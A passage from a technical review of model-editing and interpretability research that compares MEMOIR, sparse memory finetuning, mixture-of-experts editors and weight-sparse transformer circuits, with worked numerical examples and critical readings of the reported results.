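MEMOIR builds the mask by finding the largest activations at the prompt's last token and shuffling their positions with a fixed permutation. For example, the activation vector might have eight entries and the mask might keep three. If entries 1, 4 and 6 are the largest, and the shuffle sends them to positions 5, 2 and 8, the edit trains columns 2, 5 and 8. A paraphrase whose largest entries are 1, 4 and 7 shares columns 2 and 5 with the edit.

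Changing either step made the edits worse. Without the shuffle, efficacy after 1,000 edits fell from 95% to 68%, probably because the same large activations recur in many prompts, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues instead used the activations to seed a random choice of columns, efficacy stayed at 95% but generalisation fell to 31%, because a paraphrase then gets a completely different mask.

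MEMOIR also saves the mask of every edited prompt and finds the saved mask closest to a new query's mask. If the two share at least 60% of their columns, the layer uses the saved mask, so a paraphrase retrieves exactly the columns that the edit trained. Otherwise, the layer leaves out $W_m$. In the small example, the paraphrase shares 67% of its columns with the edited prompt, so the layer uses the saved mask.

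The column subsets used for different edits overlap heavily, although the paper calls them "distinct". Two random masks of this size would share about 1,170 columns, or 29% of each. After 7,000 edits, the average column has been used in 2,000 of them. Sparse masks therefore reduce interference between edits but do not eliminate it.

The sparse masks do even less to protect answers to unrelated queries. When Wang and colleagues removed MEMOIR's comparison step and used each query's own mask, specificity fell from 100% to 28%, while efficacy hardly changed. Almost all of MEMOIR's specificity comes from switching the memory off for unrelated queries, as SERAC does, and the masks mainly contribute a better way to recognise paraphrases.

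The specificity test is also easy for a switch of this kind, because it lacks the close neighbours found in CounterFact. The mask comes from the last token, so "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is" might well match the Darrieux edit closely enough to turn the memory on. Wang and colleagues also took their measures from the work on WISE, and WISE's efficacy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues let the edited model answer freely.

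Results on longer texts are mixed. After 600 corrections to invented details in biographies, MEMOIR's perplexity on the corrected text was 1.37, where 1 would be certainty, compared with 3.20 for WISE. Another test measured how often GPT-J, after training on a short description of a person or thing, assigned a high probability to a different passage about the same subject. After 75 edits, the rate was 39% with MEMOIR and 37% with WISE, compared with 21% for the unedited model. The edits therefore seem to have limited effect beyond the text used to make them. Editing takes about three hours per 1,000 facts on an A100.

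### Memory layers and the choice of slots

A model can also have a sparse memory from the start. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a large table of slots, each holding a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Both are trained weights, in contrast to the keys and values of attention. The layer turns a token's vector into a query $q$, finds the set $I$ of slots whose keys match it best, and returns

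$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

before a final gating step. This resembles a mixture-of-experts layer with a million tiny experts.

Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so memory layers use product keys. They split the query in half and compare each half with its own list of 1,000 half-keys. Each pairing of a half-key from the first list with one from the second is a slot, which gives a million slots, and a slot's score is the sum of its two half-keys' scores. Each of the 32 best slots must combine one of the 32 best half-keys from the first list with one of the 32 best from the second, so the layer needs only 2,000 comparisons and a search through 1,024 pairs.

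In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which layer 12 of 22 is a memory layer with a million slots. Four heads each select 32 slots, so a token uses at most 128. Even so, training all the slots that a new fact uses made the model forget other things, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as syntax.

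Their method, sparse memory finetuning, updates only slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. The score comes from document search, where it is called TF-IDF and picks out the words that are typical of one document:

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the current training batch uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $b(i)$ is how many of these use the slot at all. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches of web text as background.

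Suppose a batch uses only five slots, 100 times in total.

| Slot | Uses in this batch | Background batches that use it | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 9 | 4.61 | 1.38 |
| C | 15 | 499 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 6.91 | 0.69 |
| E | 5 | 99 | 2.30 | 0.12 |

If training can change only two slots, it changes the values of B and D. Slot A has the most uses, but every background batch also uses it, so changing it could affect almost any text. Selecting slots by number of uses alone would have picked A and B. All five slots still contribute to the layer's output, while the keys and the rest of the model stay fixed.

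### Learning and forgetting

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, one after another. Each training step used paraphrases of a single fact and changed 500 slots. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, using F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

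LoRA also trains few parameters, but the model uses them for every token, which probably explains why training so few did not protect it.

Part of the gap comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent (SGD) for their own method and AdamW for the others because they found that each method did best that way. With SGD, the strongest LoRA run lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score, falling from 0.14 to 0.09, but it scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for sparse memory finetuning. Full fine-tuning with SGD scored 0.65 on the new facts and lost nearly all of its NaturalQuestions score. Lin and colleagues report that their method also forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. The advantage therefore looks real, though the model started at only 0.14 on NaturalQuestions and so had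 little of that knowledge to forget.

A second experiment used 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, rewritten in many ways, and questions about their content. The model learned about equally well with all three methods, and sparse memory finetuning again caused much less forgetting than the other two.

Counting slots is an unusually direct way to measure how widely a model spreads a fact. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the model used for every paraphrase of a fact and also for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. They found 477 for the length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban, yet changing 25 slots per step was enough to teach the model the answer. They found 193 for the first American-born winner of golf's British Open, and teaching that answer required changing 100 per step. A few slots in a million can therefore be enough for a new fact, but the number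 varies, and the model may use the same slots for other facts.

Protection also depends on the background text. When Lin and colleagues ranked the slots against TriviaQA itself instead of web text, the model forgot more. A slot that matters for a rare fact may appear in none of the 1,000 background batches, and would then be scored as free to change, much as a rarely used direction is in AlphaEdit. The tests for forgetting used general questions, common-sense completions and school mathematics. They did not check whether a model that has learned about one swimmer's ban now attributes the same ban to other swimmers.

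### Adding a memory to a finished model

Few released models have memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three of Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct's feed-forward layers with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations before teaching it any facts.

They also tried scoring slots by $p_i \log(p_i/r_i)$, where $p_i$ is slot $i$'s share of the uses in the batch and $r_i$ is its share of the background, calculated from $b(i)+1$. This is the slot's contribution to the KL divergence between the batch and background distributions. For the five slots above, it gives the same order as TF-IDF, with B and D well ahead. Neither score was consistently better in the experiments. TF-IDF preserved more when the model learned from TriviaQA, and the KL score made training more stable on SimpleQA.

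The retrofitted model learned new facts within a few hundred steps and forgot little. But full fine-tuning, the baseline, learned little in the same time, so it may have been poorly tuned, and Goyal and colleagues did not compare their method with LoRA. They also did not report how close the repaired model came to the original Qwen, which a developer would need to know before discarding three layers.

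*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) adds the missing comparison with LoRA and full fine-tuning on medical exam questions, and includes a version that keeps the original layers and places the memory beside them. Each training step changes at most about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 9 million for LoRA and 494 million for full fine-tuning.

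### Why mixture-of-experts models are no easier to edit

Each token in a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts, but local changes are still difficult, partly because those experts share the output. In the routing example with eight experts, the layer gave expert 2 a weight of 0.75 and expert 6 a weight of 0.25. To shift the layer's output by 1 through expert 6 alone, an editor would have to shift that expert's own output by 4. If the router gave expert 6 a weight of 0.9 for another token with a similar key, the layer's output for that token would then shift by 3.6. Splitting the change between the two experts allows smaller shifts, and the smallest such pair is 1.2 in expert 2 and 0.4 in expert 6. The edit would still not affect a paraphrase that the router sends to other experts.

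An edit that changes a layer's output can also change which experts later layers use, because it changes the vector $x$ that their routers receive. Expert $j$'s score changes by $e_j \cdot \delta x$, where $\delta x$ is the change in $x$. In the same example, expert 4 missed selection by only 0.1, so a small change could make the router select it instead of expert 6. That would change the input to the next router, and so on through the model.

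Calculating the best change to all experts at once also takes a lot of computation, because it requires inverting a matrix that grows with the number of experts. With 128 experts and keys of length 1,000, the matrix would have 128,000 rows and 128,000 columns.

### Two editors for these models

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, adapted AlphaEdit to this setting. MoEEdit looks for changes $\Delta_n$ to the experts' output matrices $W_n$ that minimise

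$$\sum_i \Big\lVert \sum_n g_{i,n}(W_n + \Delta_n)k_{i,n} - v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_n \lVert\hat\Delta_n\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta_n = \hat\Delta_n P_n$$

where $g_{i,n}$ is expert $n$'s weight for edit $i$, $k_{i,n}$ its key and $v_i$ the output that the layer should give. Each expert has its own projection $P_n$, which removes the directions that its keys commonly use in sample text. If the expert outputs for ordinary text stay the same, later routers receive the same input. MoEEdit avoids the huge matrix by solving for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and going through them repeatedly. Four rounds were enough for one model and ten for the other.

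Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in batches of 50. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, and GPT-OSS-20B uses 4 of its 32. UnKE is an editor designed for dense models. The table gives results on CounterFact.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, unedited | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% |
| UnKE | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% |
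| MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, unedited | 11.8% | 14.7% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.4% | 58.4% | 55.7% |
| UnKE | 78.0% | 44.4% | 73.9% |
| MoEEdit | 95.9% | 44.1% | 81.1% |

On Qwen3, MoEEdit does about as well as good editors do on dense models. On GPT-OSS, it fails on more than half of the paraphrases. Fine-tuning leads it there by 14 points, although the paper calls that lead slight.

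Gu and colleagues also measured how much the edits changed routing in Qwen3's later layers. Their score was the number of experts chosen both before and after editing, divided by the number chosen at either time. MoEEdit scored 87% to 90%, so on average about half an expert changed of the eight chosen. Fine-tuning scored 24% to 30%, which means more than four of the eight changed. Removing the projection lowered MoEEdit's score to about 73%. In FisherEdit's tests, the projection made little difference in a dense model, so it may matter more in models with a router.

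The remaining changes in routing also affected facts that Gu and colleagues had not edited. The scores for an equal number of these facts were practically the same as those for the edited facts. The edits also involved more than a few experts. If the router sent each edit to 8 of 128 experts at random, a single batch of 50 edits would involve about 96% of the experts in a layer.

Maksimov and colleagues aimed for speed with MoTE, which treats all the experts' output matrices as one three-dimensional block of numbers. The experts have much of their structure in common, so MoTE builds every expert's update from a few shared patterns $G_a$:

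$$\Delta_j = U_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_a u_{j,a}\, G_a\Big)U_{\text{in}}^\top P_j$$

The numbers $u_{j,a}$, which set how much of each pattern expert $j$ receives, and the matrices $U_{\text{out}}$ and $U_{\text{in}}$ come from the original weights. Only the patterns depend on the edits, and finding them for 50 edits requires inverting a 50 by 50 matrix. MoTE does this once, for the last edited layer, and passes scaled-down versions of the solution to the layers before it.

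The next table compares the two methods on 1,000 CounterFact edits. The times leave out the search for the target values, which both methods need.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit | 97.9% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 477 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoTE | 97.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% | 77 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MoEEdit | 96.9% | 38.8% | 80.9% | 469 s |
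| GPT-OSS-20B, MoTE | 94.6% | 37.6% | 81.9% | 89 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MoEEdit | 93.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 717 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MoTE | 89.2% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 113 s |

MoTE is five to six times as fast, but its generalisation on the newest model is ten points lower, a larger gap than "comparable" quality suggests. MoEEdit's generalisation on Qwen3-30B-A3B is also 7.6 points lower here than in Gu and colleagues' test, so the scores depend noticeably on the set-up.

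MoTE's edits are also less local than sparse routing seemed to allow. Because the patterns are shared, an edit generally changes every expert in the layer, including those the router did not choose for the edited prompt. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a version without shared patterns scored 4 points higher on specificity but 13 points lower on generalisation.

### Negation, implication and belief

None of the papers on MEMOIR, sparse memory finetuning, MoEEdit or MoTE reports a test of negation, implied facts or depth of belief. There is little reason to expect the two mixture-of-experts editors to do better than AlphaEdit on these tests, because they fit new values to keys in much the same way and their papers report only the usual CounterFact and zsRE scores.

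MEMOIR would probably fail differently, because a question that depends on the Darrieux edit without resembling it, such as which language she spoke with her parents, might not match the saved mask. The memory would then stay inactive, and the model would answer from its original weights. A higher threshold makes this more likely, while a lower one activates the memory for more queries about other people.

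Sparse memory finetuning has no such switch, and it can learn from any text, including the kind of varied documents that worked best for Slocum and colleagues. In their Wikipedia experiment, Lin and colleagues already trained the model on varied rewritings of each passage, but they tested it only with direct questions.

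## Weight-sparse transformers: models trained so that their circuits can be read

Knowing what each parameter does would help in choosing how to edit a model. In an ordinary transformer this is hard to determine, because every neuron reads from and writes to nearly every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with up to about 999 of every 1,000 weights held at zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections to trace.

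### Holding most weights at zero

The models are small GPT-2-style transformers trained to predict Python code. After each training step, the training code keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights kept starts at 100% and falls over roughly the first half of training. Every weight still receives a gradient, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again.

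Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions.

### Cutting a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a block reads from or writes to an entry of the residual stream. Removing a node means freezing it at its average activation over the training text, so it carries no information about the current prompt.

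There are too many combinations of nodes to try them all, so the researchers give each node an on/off switch and train the switches by gradient descent, minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes that stay on.

The circuits they found in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between two nodes in the circuit) as those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Counting edges favours sparse models, because ten nodes that feed ten others in a dense matrix always have 100 edges, even if most of them matter little. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of them did.

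### How one model closes a string

The smallest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It determines whether a string that begins with `("` or `('` should end with `")` or `')`. Each of these two-character sequences is a single token.

In the first layer, two feed-forward neurons respond to the opening token. One, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. The other, a quote-type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

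An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head always attends to an opening quote and copies its type to the last token. A positive result makes a double quote more likely, and a negative result makes a single quote more likely.

Suppose the text has 20 tokens, and the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 while the other 19 get 0. The head then puts a weight of

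$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 19} \approx 0.89$$

on the opening quote. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for everything else, the head returns 0.89 or −0.89.

### Does the circuit show how the whole model works?

Gao and colleagues check that the circuit is sufficient by freezing everything outside it, and the model still does the task. They check that it is necessary by freezing only the circuit, and the model then does the task badly.

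A stronger test uses the circuit to predict mistakes. In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, `]]`. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. One bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, but two in 100 give only 0.02. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The complete model did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

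Drori's results suggest that a circuit can pass the sufficiency check even when the original model doesn't have the behaviour being tested. He invented a nonsense task in which the model should output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for choosing the right pronoun had about 10 nodes. Choosing which of thousands of nodes to remove is itself a kind of training, so pruning can apparently create a new behaviour.

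Some nodes also changed their role. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original. In another task, the model had to pick the pronoun for the first of two people. The two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could pass by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original model was still right 81% of the time in those cases.

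Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits that, as he acknowledges, may be less faithful. He blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training. A misleading circuit is a serious problem for model editing, because changing a node according to its role in the pruned model could have a different effect in the full model.

### The cost of readable weights

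Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and inference as dense models of similar ability. They can't use tensor cores because their zeros are scattered. On an H100, tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units. Better software could make weight-sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues expect them never to match dense ones.

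They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. None of the 20 tasks requires recalling a fact about the world, so the results don't show what a circuit for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue would look like, or whether it would be separate from the circuit for Montesquieu's.

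### Bridges to an ordinary model

Since nobody is likely to build a large weight-sparse model, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a small one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention block and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into activations for the sparse model, and a decoder that turns them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

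To intervene, the researchers choose a channel in the sparse model, such as one that represents the type of quote. They measure its activation $x$ on a double-quoted string and on the same string with a single quote, then add

$$\Delta h = s\,(x_{\text{single}} - x_{\text{double}})\,r$$

to the dense model's activations. Here $r$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, and $s$ sets the strength of the change, from 0 to 1.

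In a four-layer dense model, this sharply raised the probability of a single closing quote after a double-quoted string. A second intervention made the model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, as if the line had begun with `while`, but the effect was weaker. These results suggest that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways. The interventions changed activations for particular prompts and left the weights unchanged, so they are not model edits. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary.

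### Can a single weight be interpreted?

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for descriptions that hold across all the text a model is meant to handle. They set one feed-forward weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those tokens. One such rule is that a weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

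Each rule is scored on recovery and inverse. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, and inverse is the share that returns when it is restored only where the rule does *not* apply. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.3401, recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else instead brings the loss down only to 2.3408, inverse is 20%. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 75%, inverse is at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

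The table shows how many of the nonzero weights passed on text that the rule's author had not seen. The last column counts only those with a reliably high score across ten such samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column.)

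Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 points but didn't change the order of the four models. The rules are limited to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning would fail the test even if it had a clear purpose. Still, most nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable short description so far.

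An editor can use a good rule to identify when a weight matters, which helps in predicting side effects. If inverse is low, removing the weight does little harm outside the cases the rule covers. But the rule doesn't describe what the weight computes, so it is little help in deciding how to change the weight to produce a particular new answer.

### Splitting a dense matrix into sparse ones

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a way to get sparse connections without training a new model. Sparse Weight Decomposition approximates a finished model's weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses them to minimise the average of

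$$\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

over input vectors $h$ from sample text, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. As with ROME's matrix $C$, this makes the result most accurate in directions that are common in the sample.

Yan and colleagues extract a circuit by ranking the units by their estimated effect on a task and keeping the highest-ranked ones. They then check whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary, as before. When they replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small or in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, the circuits usually needed fewer edges than those from methods that train a replacement for part of the model.

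They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights. After further training on 20.6 million tokens, the model's loss was 3.44. A model of the same sparsity trained from scratch reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The smaller token count excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2. Both models were only about 68% sparse, so the comparison provides little evidence about the much sparser models whose circuits Gao and colleagues could read. Yan and colleagues also warn that a matrix can have many such decompositions, so the units are not necessarily the model's own parts.

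### Edits guided by readable parts

Hase and colleagues' results on causal tracing are a reason not to assume that a readable circuit shows where to edit. A circuit can suggest an edit, but researchers have to make the edit and measure its side effects to show that it stays local.

Yan and colleagues did this for one prompt, "The opposite of up is", in the original dense GPT-2 Small. They used one unit's column $a$ of $A$, the vector that the unit reads, to make a rank-one change that favoured "down" over "left". As in ROME, the edit affects other inputs in proportion to their overlap with a vector, which here is $a$ rather than $C^{-1}k_*$.

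The strongest edit increased "down"'s lead over "left" from 3.26 to 3.48 and barely affected seven unrelated prompts. At similar strengths, it had smaller side effects than edits with LoRA or a randomly chosen unit. But a rank-one change built directly from the prompt's key, which is essentially ROME's update with $C$ set to the identity, did even better. The model already preferred "down" before the edit, and none of the seven prompts was a close neighbour such as "The opposite of left is".

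*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applies a broader test to another way of splitting up a dense model, decomposing a 67-million-parameter model into rank-one components. The model's output had to stay nearly the same when any combination of the components judged unimportant for an input was weakened, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This is stricter than removing all those components at once, which can hide errors that cancel out.

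Goodfire (2026), in *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, tried to remove this model's ability to predict German. Training the strengths of 16 components worked but often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too, because most of the components were labelled as being about foreign languages in general. Changing the strength of the one component labelled as German reduced the model's German to chance and left French and Spanish almost intact. It still damaged Italian, which suggests that the label was incomplete. LoRA training in the same matrix damaged all three languages, so choosing the right matrix was not enough.

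This is the best evidence here that readable parts can make an edit more precise, though removing a language is a much coarser edit than changing a fact. The model was dense, and finding the component before the edit required a large amount of text.

As of late 2026, no published test seems to have edited a weight-sparse model to give a chosen new answer and measured the effect on similar inputs. Gao and colleagues have released their models and circuits, so others could run such a test. For example, an editor could reverse the weight that carries the quote type into the attention head in the string-closing circuit, then check how the model's other predictions change on ordinary code. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and closing strings uses only nine of them.
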